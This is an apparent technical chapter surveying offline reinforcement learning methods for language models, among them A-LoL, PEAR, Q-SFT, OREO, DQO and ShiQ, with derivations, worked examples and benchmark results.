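Every importance ratio starts at 1, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model. The ratios then spread quickly, since each is a product over all the tokens in a response. If 40 tokens each become 5 per cent more likely, the ratio is 1.05 to the power 40, or about 7, and if they each become 5 per cent less likely, it is 0.13. Two responses with the same advantage can therefore differ in weight by a factor of 55 after small changes to the model. A response that becomes more likely also gets more weight, which makes it more likely still.

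When Baheti and colleagues left the ratio unlimited, its fluctuations soon made the loss an invalid number. They therefore clip the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε = 0.9, which gives a range of 0.1 to 1.9. A response whose ratio falls outside this range still contributes to the gradient, weighted by the nearest limit, whereas PPO's clipping can remove its gradient entirely.

Even this wide range is narrow for a whole response, because a 40-token response reaches the upper limit when its average token is only 1.6 per cent more likely than before. In practice, 66 per cent of the ratios were above the range and 23 per cent were below it, so about nine in ten were clipped to either 1.9 or 0.1.

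The main method has three variants, each of which changes this factor:

- A-LoL (ref. free) sets the ratio to 1, which leaves imitation weighted by the advantage.
- A-LoL sequence, despite its name, gives every token its own ratio and clips each one separately. The advantage is still the same for all tokens in the response.
- A-LoL KL replaces the ratio with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

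Only 24 per cent of the token ratios in A-LoL sequence fell outside the clipping range, so clipping preserves far more of the differences between them. But the token ratios do not follow from the derivation, because each one leaves out how much the probability of the surrounding text has changed. On a task about the causes and effects of everyday events, the KL variant over-optimised its penalty and the model's output degenerated.

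### Which responses survive

A-LoL discards every response with a negative advantage. This differs from an ordinary filter because the threshold depends on the prompt. For example, A-LoL discards a response that scores 0.6 if the reference model averages 0.7 on the same prompt, but keeps it if the reference model averages 0.4.

In the assistant data, about 46,000 of the 143,000 preferred responses had negative advantages. Baheti and colleagues read the 50 lowest and found 26 that were unsafe, two that expressed inappropriate opinions, and 22 that were just not very good. Human annotators had preferred all of these to some alternative. Computing the advantages took four hours, but training needed 6,093 steps instead of 9,000, and the whole process finished sooner than plain fine-tuning.

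Another experiment tested the selection on data of known quality. In these conversations, each reply should stick to a given passage of text. Earlier researchers had found that only 24 per cent of the original replies were faithful, and had made a cleaner collection by rewriting bad ones. A-LoL discarded 39 per cent of the original data but only 10 per cent of the cleaned data. A-LoL sequence, trained only on the original data, earned a reward of 2.88, practically the same as the 2.89 of a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the cleaned data. By that measure, selection worked about as well as rewriting. But the human-written test replies earned only 2.76, so the reward is an imperfect guide to quality.

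A-LoL also draws the surviving responses with probability proportional to their advantage, which Baheti and colleagues call priority sampling. Because the loss is also multiplied by the advantage, a response with twice the advantage has four times the influence. This squaring does not follow from the derivation, but models trained with priority sampling reached a higher validation reward than models trained on responses drawn uniformly at random.

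### How GOLD differs

GOLD, an earlier algorithm by Pang and He, starts from a similar derivation but keeps tokens as separate actions. It replaces the reference model's probability in the importance ratio with a constant, so a token's weight is in effect its probability under the current policy, and training concentrates on tokens that are already likely. A token with a probability of 0.9 has 45 times the weight of one with a probability of 0.02, unless a lower limit raises the smaller weight. In A-LoL sequence, both tokens start with a ratio of 1. GOLD's reward for each token is the reference model's log-probability, so there is no obvious place for an outside score.

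To compare the two, Baheti and colleagues built a version of GOLD that multiplies its token weights by one reward per response. Its closest counterpart is R-LoL, which also uses raw rewards. In the Reddit experiment described below, GOLD's replies received slightly higher rewards than R-LoL's but were more repetitive. After training on upvoted replies, 41 per cent of the three-word sequences in GOLD's output were distinct, compared with 60 per cent for R-LoL.

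### Learning from upvoted and downvoted Reddit replies

The Reddit experiment tested whether A-LoL can learn from poor data and pursue several goals at once. Baheti and colleagues collected 88,000 comment-reply pairs with high votes and 87,000 with negative votes. They fine-tuned DialoGPT, a dialogue model with 355 million parameters, on each set to get two reference models, and then applied each method for three more passes through the data. The reward was the sum of five scores, each between 0 and 1, for fluency, safety, engagement, the estimated probability of upvotes, and variety of wording.

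| Method | Reward after upvoted replies | Reward after downvoted replies |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2.93 | 2.87 |
| Reward-weighted imitation | 2.97 | 2.93 |
| GOLD with response rewards | 3.03 | 3.05 |
| R-LoL | 2.95 | 2.91 |
| A-LoL (ref. free) | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| A-LoL | 3.15 | 3.14 |
| A-LoL sequence | 3.28 | 3.18 |
| A-LoL KL | 3.18 | 3.18 |

Most of the gain came from using advantages. R-LoL barely improved on the reference model, probably because rewards near 2.9 differ too little to work well as weights. A reply that scores 3.3 gets only a third more weight than one that scores 2.5. Subtracting 2.9 gives the first reply an advantage of +0.4 and the second −0.4, so A-LoL drops the second. Adding the whole-response ratio to the reference-free variant made almost no difference, which fits the finding that clipping reduced the ratio to an on/off switch. Token ratios helped more,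 at least on the upvoted data.

A-LoL discarded about 36 per cent of the upvoted replies and 48 per cent of the downvoted ones. Baheti and colleagues conclude that it extracts a useful signal even from bad data, and that models trained on downvoted replies almost close the gap with those trained on upvoted ones. But the two reference models differed by only 0.06 and the best trained models by 0.10, so the downvoted replies were never much worse by these five scores. Most of the remaining difference was in the estimated probability of upvotes, which was 0.57 for A-LoL sequence after training on upvoted data and 0.48 after training on downvoted data. The conversations with rewritten replies are a better test of resistance to poor data.

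Adding up scores can reward useless replies. When the researchers ran PPO on the same task, it earned 3.06 on both data sets with replies such as "I'm not sure what you mean", which are fluent and safe but useless. A-LoL has less opportunity to learn such replies because it trains only on replies that people wrote to particular comments.

### Baselines and token weights without a learned critic

A-LoL still needs a small critic to predict V. If the log contains several responses to the same prompt, their average score can replace the critic's prediction. In *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to CodeNet, a collection of programs that people wrote for about 4,000 programming problems. They train on groups of four Python solutions to the same problem, with at least one correct and one incorrect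 solution in each group. The score is 1 for a correct program, −0.1 for a program that fails its tests, −0.5 if it is too slow, −0.6 if it crashes, and −1 if it does not compile.

The simplest version subtracts the average reward of the other three solutions from each solution's reward. In a group with one correct program, one that fails its tests, one that crashes and one that does not compile, the advantages are about +1.57, +0.10, −0.57 and −1.10. The program that fails its tests gets a positive weight because the two worse programs pull the average of the others below its own reward, so training makes a wrong answer slightly more likely. A baseline averaged over only three solutions is bound to be noisy. It also measures how well the human programmers did on the problem, whereas A-LoL's baseline measures how well the model does.

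The second version subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. On the hardest problems of the APPS+ benchmark, this raised the share that a 7-billion-parameter model solved at the first attempt from 1.42 to 2.67 per cent, and the share it solved at least once in ten attempts from 8.22 to 11.54 per cent. Plain fine-tuning lowered these shares to 1.38 and 6.29 per cent. On introductory problems, plain fine-tuning did better than the second version, solving 9.21 per cent at the first attempt compared with 7.72 per cent. No form of training helped on MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks where the model already scored 64.4 per cent.

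The second version raised the share of interview-level problems solved by a model with 0.5 billion parameters only from 0.06 to 0.59 per cent. A third version, which takes the exponential of the advantage, reached 2.15 per cent, compared with 1.87 per cent for plain fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues suggest that small models need rewards on a different scale. Another likely reason is that exponential weights are always positive, so the method only imitates examples, which probably helps a model that can solve almost nothing more than learning to avoid mistakes would.

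Each training run used one data-centre GPU and did not have to generate any programs. Runs took less than 30 hours with the larger model and less than 5 with the smaller. But Wu and colleagues did not systematically search over learning rates or rewards. The approach also needs many answers to each prompt to average over, which the support log would not provide because each chat happened once.

A different 2026 method finds separate weights for tokens, again without training a critic. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, start from correct solutions that another model wrote, and ask of each token whether the model in training could plausibly continue as the recorded solution did. In their method, PEAR, the weight of token t is

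G_t = γ^(T−t) × the product over later tokens j of πθ(y_j)/πβ(y_j)

where T is the length of the solution, γ is a discount of 0.999, and πβ is the model that wrote the data. A token gets little weight if it leads into an argument that the trained model would almost never complete in that way.

Multiplying the reward by the ratio of the remaining tokens is a standard way to estimate how well one policy would do from another policy's records. Here every retained solution is correct and has a reward of 1, while the failures would contribute 0. Apart from the discount and clipping, the weight G_t therefore estimates the action value Q of its token under the current policy, using a single continuation. This estimate needs no critic but is extremely noisy. Zhang and colleagues limit the logarithm of each token's ratio to between −0.08 and 0.3, and that of the final weight to between −10 and 5,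 which still permits weights from 0.00005 to 148. They also tested one ratio for the whole solution and one for each block of tokens, and both beat ordinary fine-tuning.

PEAR is meant to prepare a model for later online training, and immediately after the offline stage the model may score no better than one given plain fine-tuning. The benefits appear after training with GRPO, an online method related to PPO that compares several fresh responses to each prompt. PEAR raised the accuracy of three Qwen models after GRPO by 4 to 6 percentage points, averaged over several mathematics benchmarks. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek, it raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 5 to 35 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this result, the most favourable, to an unusually large mismatch between this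 model and the one that wrote the data. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 35 per cent on the same measure with or without PEAR.

Weighting each token by its own ratio alone did worse than plain fine-tuning: after online training, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 30 per cent, against 36 for plain fine-tuning and 41 for PEAR. In A-LoL's Reddit experiment, however, weighting by the token's own ratio worked best. The two ratios have different denominators. A-LoL divides by the probability under the policy's own starting point, so all tokens begin with equal weight. The version tested here divides by the probability under the model that wrote the data, so from the first step it favours tokens that are already likely under the trained model, whether or not they lead to a useful result.

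### What failed responses are worth

Suppose the support log contains two stock replies, each used in 100 chats, and the first solved 40 problems while the second solved 60. If training drops the failures and imitates all the successes equally, the model gives the first reply a probability of 40 per cent. A-LoL's clipped ratio would reduce this to about 3 per cent, because it gives a reply more weight as the reply becomes more likely. Training on successes alone is enough here only because each reply occurs 100 times. In a log where every response is different, dropping a failed response removes the only direct evidence about it.

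Keeping failures with negative weights is risky, though. With advantages of +0.5 for a success and −0.5 for a failure, the first reply has a total weight of −10, and the loss can fall without limit as the reply's probability approaches zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* explains why this is mainly an offline problem. In online training, a response that has become rare seldom turns up in new samples, so the model stops unlearning it. Offline training keeps reusing the same failure from a fixed log. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that the push to lower its probability even grows, because the gradient of a log-probability increases as the probability shrinks. One remedy, which resembles GOLD's weighting, multiplies the update by the response's current probability, adjusted for length.

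*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* solves the problem by nearly reversing A-LoL's choices. It gives successes a constant ratio of 1, so the probability of good but unlikely responses still rises quickly. For failures it uses the true ratio, capped at 1 with no lower limit, so a failure has less effect on training as the model becomes less likely to produce it. In tests on school-level mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, training on correct solutions alone was stable but substantially less accurate. The method worked best when successes made up about 10 to 20 per cent of the effective data. In repeated rounds of sampling and training, keeping one correct solution per problem and filling the rest of the data with failures raised accuracy from 75.4 to 79.6 per cent.

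Baheti and colleagues found the opposite in their own check, where removing negative advantages improved training. But their clipping never lets the ratio fall below 0.1, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* proves that with negative rewards, any lower limit above zero leaves the objective unbounded. Their check therefore shows only that failures do harm under A-LoL's clipping rule, and failures may still contain something useful.

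PEAR has an optional version that also trains the model away from failed solutions, using one ratio for each whole solution. With this version, training on 50,000 correct and 50,000 failed solutions to logic puzzles gave better results after online training than training on the same amount of purely correct data.

A failed solution can also be mostly right. In one experiment in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), 35 per cent of the selected negative examples were nearly correct. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) notes that giving the whole response a single negative weight penalises its good steps along with its mistakes. When training includes several responses to the same prompt, the successful ones partly cancel this effect on the tokens they share with the failed ones. Training on one response per prompt lacks this correction, so *FlashREINFORCE* examines penalising only the tokens in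 a failed response where the model was most uncertain.

Some researchers train models to imitate failed attempts. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), models fine-tuned only on mathematical reasoning that led to wrong answers beat models fine-tuned only on correct reasoning on many benchmarks, especially outside mathematics. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) offers the plausible explanation that most intermediate steps in such attempts are correct. When the researchers replaced a mixed set with an equally large one containing more distinct correct solutions, the general reasoning score hardly changed (43.4 against 43.7). *RIFT* (2026) also reuses responses that a filter would reject, weighting them by reward.

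These results come from reasoning problems, where a long and mostly sound argument can end in a wrong number. Copying a support reply that tells a customer to delete the wrong file is worse than copying such an argument.

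## Writing values into the model's own probabilities: Q-SFT and OREO

A-LoL avoids token values because they are hard to learn from a single score, but other researchers have tried to make them easier to learn. ILQL predicts Q with a head that starts from random weights. The head uses the language model's internal representations but not its token probabilities, which already separate sensible continuations from nonsensical ones. If those probabilities could represent values, training would start from what the model learned in pretraining instead of from random weights.

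Hong and colleagues make this argument for their 2024 method Q-SFT (Q-learning via supervised fine-tuning), and they also see a problem with learning values by regression. A Q head is trained with squared error on targets that move whenever the critic changes, and earlier research by Farebrother and colleagues attributes the disappointing results of value learning in large networks to the resulting instability. Cross-entropy, the loss used in both pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, has scaled far better. Q-SFT therefore learns values by applying a cross-entropy loss to the model's existing token probabilities.

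### Turning a value into a probability

Q-SFT requires total rewards between 0 and 1, so that a value can take the place of a probability. The rewards in the support log already meet this condition. If a game deducts one point per question, its rewards need shifting as well as scaling. The shift has to apply to the game's total, because adding a constant to every turn would reward long games.

Suppose for now that each recorded token a has a known value w. The loss for that token is

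−w log p(a|s) − Σ_{b≠a} [(1 − w)/(|A| − 1)] log p(b|s)

where |A| is the size of the vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning puts all the weight on the recorded token. Q-SFT puts only w on it and spreads the leftover weight, 1 − w, evenly over all the other tokens.

The leftover preserves the absolute size of the values. Probabilities must add up to 1, so if every recorded token at a given point had a value of 0.3 and the loss only multiplied each token's term by 0.3, training would reproduce the behaviour model's probabilities unchanged. With the leftover spread elsewhere, training produces about 0.3 times those probabilities.

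Because the weights for each recorded token add up to 1, the loss is smallest when every token's probability equals the average weight it receives:

p(a|s) = μ(a|s) w(s,a) + Σ_{b≠a} μ(b|s) (1 − w(s,b))/(|A| − 1)

With some 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the sum is at most about 0.00002. The learned probability is therefore very nearly the behaviour model's probability times the value, and dividing by μ recovers the value. Q-SFT uses this division to calculate the weights, which nobody knows in advance:

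w(s,a) = r + γ max_b p(b|s′)/μ(b|s′)

This is a Bellman target, the reward plus the discounted value of the best next token. Q-SFT first fine-tunes μ on the log as usual. It then trains a second copy of the pretrained model to output p. The p in the target comes from a third copy that is updated slowly.

### A two-step example

In the film example, suppose that 90 per cent of reviews begin with "was" and always score 0.6, while the other 10 per cent begin with "wasn't". Suppose also that a fifth of the "wasn't" reviews continue with "just" and score 1, that the rest continue with "good" and score 0, and that there is no discount.

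After "wasn't", the learned probability is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for "just" and 0.8 × 0 = 0 for "good". Dividing by their frequencies, 0.2 and 0.8, gives values of 1 and 0. The higher value, 1, becomes the target for "wasn't", while the target for "was" is 0.6. One step earlier, "wasn't" gets a probability of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and "was" gets 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The remaining 0.36 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Dividing by the frequencies of 0.1 and 0.9 gives the correct values, 1 and 0.6. ILQL's expectile gave "wasn't" only 0.69 at τ = 0.9.

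Hong and colleagues state that the learned probabilities satisfy

Q⋆(s,a) ≥ p(a|s) ≥ Q⋆(s,a) μ(a|s)

for every token whose Q⋆ is at least 1/(|A| − 1), where Q⋆ is the value under the best possible continuation. The lower bound holds because the leftover weight can only add to μ times the target. The upper bound would make p a conservative estimate, one that never overrates a token. It holds at the last token, where the condition ensures that the leftover is too small to lift p above Q⋆.

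Before the last token, the upper bound can fail because the target divides a tiny leftover weight by a probability that may be even smaller. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the reviews beginning "The movie was" continues with "purple" and scores 0. In a vocabulary of 50,001 tokens, "purple" receives 0.4/50,000 = 0.000008 in leftover weight from the other reviews. Dividing by its frequency of 0.00001 gives it a value of 0.8, above the normal continuation's 0.6. The target for "was" rises to 0.8 and its learned probability to 0.72, above its true value of 0.6. For tokens that never occur in the data, the ratio has no upper limit. A neural network will not reproduce such small probabilities exactly, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice, but the theorem does not rule it out.

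### The weighted model is a critic

Although Q-SFT's loss looks like weighted imitation, the model it trains is not the policy. At decoding, Q-SFT combines that model with the behaviour model:

π(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) exp(β p(a|s))

Generating text therefore requires two full language models, as it does with ILQL.

This rule puts p in the exponent instead of the recovered value p/μ, so a good but rare token gains little weight. In the film example, with β = 4, the share of reviews beginning with "wasn't" falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, even though this opening has the higher value. Using the recovered values would raise it to 36 per cent. With β = 1, which Hong and colleagues use for Twenty Questions, web shopping and household tasks, the critic can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 2.72, because p lies between 0 and 1. This limit makes large errors in a single step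 unlikely, but it also means that any big improvement has to come from many small changes.

Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) object in *ShiQ* that Q-SFT adds its link to the behaviour model only after training and so does not guarantee the best policy even under ideal conditions, and the film example supports their objection.

### How Q-SFT compares with ILQL and plain fine-tuning

Hong and colleagues tested Q-SFT on three language games and on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which a model finds and moves objects by typing commands. They used GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters) for the games and LLaVA-1.6, which also processes images, for ALFWorld. For the prompting baseline, they instructed the much larger GPT-3.5, or GPT-4V for ALFWorld, to reason before each action.

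| Task | Prompting | Plain fine-tuning | ILQL | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (score) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Wordle (score) | −4.96 | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 |
| Twenty Questions (score) | −13.2 | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |
| ALFWorld: pick (% success) | 45 | 38 | 28 | 39 |
| ALFWorld: examine | 19 | 15 | 7 | 21 |
| ALFWorld: clean | 17 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| ALFWorld: heat | 7 | 11 | 5 | 14 |
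| ALFWorld: cool | 12 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| ALFWorld: pick two | 24 | 18 | 15 | 21 |

Q-SFT beat plain fine-tuning on every task. ILQL did worse than plain fine-tuning at chess and on four of the six kinds of household task, which supports the complaint that a fresh value head wastes pretraining. With 100 evaluations, a success rate near 20 per cent has a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference on any one household task may be due to chance. Across all six, however, Q-SFT succeeded 22 per cent of the time on average, compared with 14 per cent for plain fine-tuning and 10 per cent for ILQL.

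ILQL was slightly ahead at Wordle. The Wordle and chess models started from random weights because the text of these games is unlike ordinary language, so they had no pretraining to preserve. We would therefore expect the near-tie at Wordle from the pretraining argument. Q-SFT's lead at chess must have another cause, perhaps the change from regression to cross-entropy.

Results from simulated robots support the same conclusion. On two manipulation tasks without pretraining, Q-SFT succeeded in 94 and 64 per cent of attempts, compared with 92 and 68 per cent for Q-transformer, a value-based method designed for robot control. Q-SFT learned faster early in training.

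Learning values improved on imitation, but in the chess and household settings it did not produce a model better than its data. The chess data came from a strong chess program playing at various strengths, and its average score of 0.21 was higher than any trained model's. The household data came from a prompted GPT-3.5 that completed 34 per cent of its tasks, and Q-SFT exceeded that rate only on the easiest kind of task.

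In WebShop, a model searches an online shop for a product that fits a customer's description and is scored from 0 to 1 on how well its purchase matches. Q-SFT scored 0.63 on 100 held-out requests, compared with 0.60 for prompted GPT-3.5, 0.57 for an offline version of the value-based method ArCHer, and 0.55 for plain fine-tuning.

Hong and colleagues tested the pretraining argument most directly by varying the size of the model. They trained ILQL and Q-SFT on a tenth of the Twenty Questions data, so that prior knowledge would matter more, using GPT-2 medium and versions about two and five times as large. Q-SFT clearly outperformed ILQL with the larger models. This fits the claim that a better pretrained model gives Q-SFT a better start, but the two methods differ in both their loss and their initial weights, and ILQL's regression may get harder as networks grow. Training a fresh head with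 Q-SFT's loss would have separated the two explanations.

### The soft Bellman equation

OREO, short for offline reasoning optimization, puts the values into the policy itself, so the trained model can generate text alone. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, begin with the familiar goal of earning reward while staying close to a reference model. For each token, the policy pays a penalty of

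η log [π(a|s)/πref(a|s)]

which is positive for tokens that it has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. (Wang and colleagues write β for η.) Let V(s) be the highest expected total of future reward minus future penalties from the text s, and Q(s,a) the same total after token a, before subtracting the penalty for a itself.

At each step, the best policy has the exponential form that Peng and colleagues derived, with the reference model in place of the behaviour model:

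π⋆(a|s) = πref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/η) / Z(s)

The best attainable total is η log Z(s), so this is V(s). Taking logarithms of the formula for π⋆ and multiplying by η gives

η log [π⋆(a|s)/πref(a|s)] = Q(s,a) − V(s)

so the change in a token's log-probability, times η, is its advantage. Since adding a token leads to a known next text s′, Q(s,a) equals r + V(s′). Substituting this gives the soft Bellman equation:

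V(s) − V(s′) = r − η log [π⋆(a|s)/πref(a|s)]

"Soft" refers to how V combines the values of the possible tokens, using a smooth version of the maximum, V(s) = η log Σ_a πref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/η). In the film example, with the recorded frequencies as the reference and η = 0.03, the setting Wang and colleagues use, "The movie wasn't" has a value of 0.95.

Conversely, if a policy and a value function satisfy the equation for every text and every token, they are the optimal ones. Wang and colleagues prove this by extending a 2017 result from path consistency learning, a method that trains a policy and its values to be consistent with each other along recorded sequences.

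### OREO's losses and the weights they imply

OREO trains a policy and a separate value network, and penalises them where they break the equation. In reasoning tasks the reward R arrives only at the end, so Wang and colleagues add up the equation from token t to the end of the response. With ℓ_i standing for log [πθ(a_i|s_i)/πref(a_i|s_i)], the result is

V(s_t) = R − η Σ_{i≥t} ℓ_i

The value loss is the average over all tokens of

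[V(s_t) − R + η Σ_{i≥t} ℓ_i]²

The policy loss uses the same squared error but treats the ℓ values of later tokens as constants, so each squared term changes the probability of only one token. Wang and colleagues add a small penalty on the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model to stabilize training. There is no bootstrapping, because the target contains the actual outcome.

Differentiating the policy loss shows how it is related to weighted imitation. Leaving out the extra penalty, the gradient for token t is −2η w_t ∇log πθ(a_t|s_t), with

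w_t = [R − η Σ_{i>t} ℓ_i − V(s_t)] − η ℓ_t

Ordinary fine-tuning has the same gradient with a constant positive weight. The part in brackets estimates the token's advantage from one recorded outcome, and the last term subtracts what the policy has already learned. For a token with an advantage of 0.02 and η = 0.03, the weight starts at 0.02. It has halved once the token is 40 per cent more likely than under the reference model, and it reaches zero at 1.95 times the reference probability. Above that, the weight is negative and training lowers the token's probability.

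A token with a negative advantage has a negative weight from the start, so OREO learns from failed responses that A-LoL would discard. Training stops lowering the token's probability once the squared error reaches its minimum, but at η = 0.03 that minimum can be very far away. A token with an advantage of −0.5 reaches it only after becoming 17 million times less likely, which helps explain the need for the extra penalty.

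The small η can also make stitching slow. A recorded response may fail because of a mistake that follows a good opening. As the policy learns to avoid the mistake, the mistake's ℓ becomes negative and the term −ηℓ raises the estimate for the opening, so the failure counts less and less against the opening. This correction takes the place of bootstrapping. In the film example, "wasn't" overtakes "was" only once "good" is about 26 million times less likely after "wasn't" than under the reference model.

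### What OREO achieved

Wang and colleagues tested OREO on GSM8K, which contains school-level mathematics problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems. They sampled 10 or 16 solutions per training problem once, before training, and scored each 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The log therefore came from the starting model, which makes the task easier than learning from people or from another model. They compared OREO with baselines including direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse response, and KTO, a variant that does not need pairs.

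| Method | Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B, MATH | DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 73.5 | 47.5 | 82.9 | 46.8 |
| Filtered imitation | 74.9 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 47.2 |
| DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 | 82.4 | 47.2 |
| KTO | 73.4 | 48.3 | 82.5 | 46.9 |
| OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 49.2 |

OREO led in all four columns, by 2.0 to 2.4 percentage points over the next best method. Filtered imitation matched or beat DPO in every column, and the soft Bellman equation suggests why. DPO uses the equation summed over the whole response. In that sum, V appears only at the start, and it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO therefore has no separate equation for each token and cannot identify which step was wrong.

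On a text-only version of ALFWorld, a 2-billion-parameter model completed 106 of 134 tasks in unfamiliar rooms after OREO training, compared with 93 after DPO, 92 after filtered imitation and 90 after plain fine-tuning. In familiar rooms, it completed 113 of 140 tasks after OREO and 111 after filtered imitation. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain in unfamiliar rooms to learning from failed attempts, which filtered imitation does not use. These success rates are much higher than Q-SFT's, but comparing them would be unfair to Q-SFT because OREO's starting model had already learned from expert examples with written reasoning.

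Wang and colleagues also varied the unit of credit on the mathematics problems. A response-level version, which applies the policy loss only at the start of the response so that all its tokens share one error, did worse than the token-level version. A step-level version, which treats a whole line or sentence of reasoning as one action, performed about as well as the token-level one and slightly better on GSM8K. They suspect that the value network is too inaccurate at individual tokens and that its noise disturbs the policy.

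OREO can also repeat the cycle with new solutions sampled from the improved policy, but it is then no longer purely offline. It kept improving over three rounds, while filtered imitation began to level off.

### Two places to look for the same value

If the soft Bellman equation held exactly, the separate value network would be redundant after training. The change in V over a reasoning step would equal η times the change in the step's log-probability, so the advantages could be computed from the policy. Wang and colleagues compared the value network's estimates with the values implied by the policy on individual problems. In one, the model wrongly added $50 and $30. The value network's estimate fell from 0.816 to 0.385, an advantage of −0.431, while the policy's log-probabilities implied a much smaller drop. On a harder problem, the value network rated the correct next step higher, but the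 policy's implied values did not.

This casts some doubt on writing values into probabilities. Wang and colleagues suggest that the output layer is the bottleneck. A language model calculates the probabilities of all possible next tokens from one internal state, before any of them is added to the text, whereas the value network processes the text with the new token included and can work out its consequences. The two cases illustrate this explanation but do not establish it. With η = 0.03, incomplete training would also make the policy's implied advantages too small.

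OREO's policy can generate text alone, but its value network can improve the results by guiding a search. Wang and colleagues keep B partial solutions, generate B possible next steps for each, and retain the B best of the resulting B² candidates. With B = 7, which means generating 49 candidate steps at each stage, the relative improvement in accuracy over greedy decoding was 11.4 per cent on GSM8K and 17.9 per cent on a 500-problem subset of MATH. In ALFWorld, they sampled several actions and chose the one with the highest value. The success rate rose quickly as the number of samples increased to about five.

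### Direct Q-function Optimization

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, derived nearly the same method as OREO in a different way. Their method, DQO, starts from soft actor-critic, a method from robotics that trains separate networks for Q, V and the policy, and removes the Q network by calculating Q from the policy's log-probability and V. Without its extra features, DQO is the same as a simplified form of OREO. One extra feature multiplies the loss by the importance ratio of the whole response, capped at about 2.72, to correct for differences between the recorded responses and the current policy. Another, the parameter λ, controls how much the targets rely on observed outcomes (λ = 1) or on later value estimates (λ below 1).

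DQO worked best at λ = 1, with no bootstrapping, which is also how OREO trains its values. With a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, reducing λ to 0.95 lowered DQO's accuracy from 64.5 to 60.2 per cent on GSM8K and from 24.9 to 22.6 per cent on MATH. This small change in λ greatly reduces the weight on the observed outcome, to less than 1 per cent for a target set 100 tokens before the end. Removing the importance ratio from the policy loss reduced GSM8K accuracy to below 59 per cent.

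DQO beat its baselines on both models that Ji and colleagues tested, though sometimes narrowly. On Gemma, it scored 64.5 per cent on GSM8K, while DPO scored 63.5. On a Qwen model that had learned to write long solutions, DQO reached 74.2 per cent on MATH, compared with 71.4 for filtered imitation and 58.6 before training. Wang and colleagues later reimplemented DQO and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with it on their own data. DQO scored 75.1 per cent on GSM8K to OREO's 77.3, and 49.4 on MATH to OREO's 52.5. They had no access to the original code, and researchers rarely tune other people's methods as carefully as their own, so these results are weak evidence that OREO is better.

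### ShiQ: values without a value network

OREO and DQO still train a second network for V. ShiQ, a 2025 method from the company Cohere, removes it by using a number that language models normally waste. Before a model produces probabilities, it calculates a raw score, or logit, for each token. It then takes the exponential of every logit and divides by the total. Adding the same constant to all the logits changes nothing, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10. But the logarithm of the total of the exponentials does change, from 2.41 to 12.41. ShiQ stores V in this spare number. Clavier and colleagues write the logarithm as v and set

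V(s) = η [v(s) − vref(s)]

where vref is the same quantity for the reference model. Putting this into OREO's summed equation produces a single squared error for the policy to minimise. The idea of treating logits as Q-values is older than Q-SFT, since Guo and colleagues used it for text generation in 2022, and it also underlies trajectory Bellman residual minimization, another recent method.

Subtracting vref makes the loss zero at the start of training if all rewards are zero, so the model stays as it is. The reference model's logits are poor estimates of value because nothing in pretraining controls their overall level. Without the subtraction, the loss would push the model to correct that level even with zero reward, which might damage its probabilities. This improves on the original argument for Q-SFT because it keeps the pretrained probabilities without assuming that the pretrained logits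 are already values. After training, ShiQ needs only one model to generate text.

In a small grid test, a simulated agent could collect 4 points on the way to a goal worth 3. ShiQ consistently found both rewards, while DPO and a contrastive method called CoPG, which learn from one total per attempt, missed the 4 points. Clavier and colleagues then trained Cohere models with 7 billion parameters. On assistant conversations with one reward per response, ShiQ and CoPG earned similar rewards, although CoPG needs two responses per prompt and ShiQ needs only one. On multi-turn tasks in which a model calls software functions, ShiQ could use the position of each reward, and it did better than both CoPG and a multi-turn version of DPO. Clavier and colleagues did not compare ShiQ with Q-SFT, OREO or DQO, the closest alternatives, so the benefit of removing the value network remains untested against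 them.

Separate value heads are still in use. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* uses ILQL alongside a simpler method that trains a Q head directly on observed returns. ShiQ also inherits the assumption of a reliable reward model, which Clavier and colleagues concede is rare in practice. Its only protection against wrong rewards is the penalty for leaving the reference model, and rearranging the networks would not fix this weakness.

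## The case for training on fresh samples: online PPO

The case for online training is that it scores the trained model's own replies, which contain different mistakes from those in the log. A human expert rarely refers to a menu that does not exist, so the log has few examples of how to continue a chat after that mistake. Even if each token has only a 0.1 per cent chance of leading into text unlike anything in the log, 39 per cent of 500-token replies will reach such text. Online training covers these situations as often as the model gets into them, so the model can learn both to avoid them and to recover.

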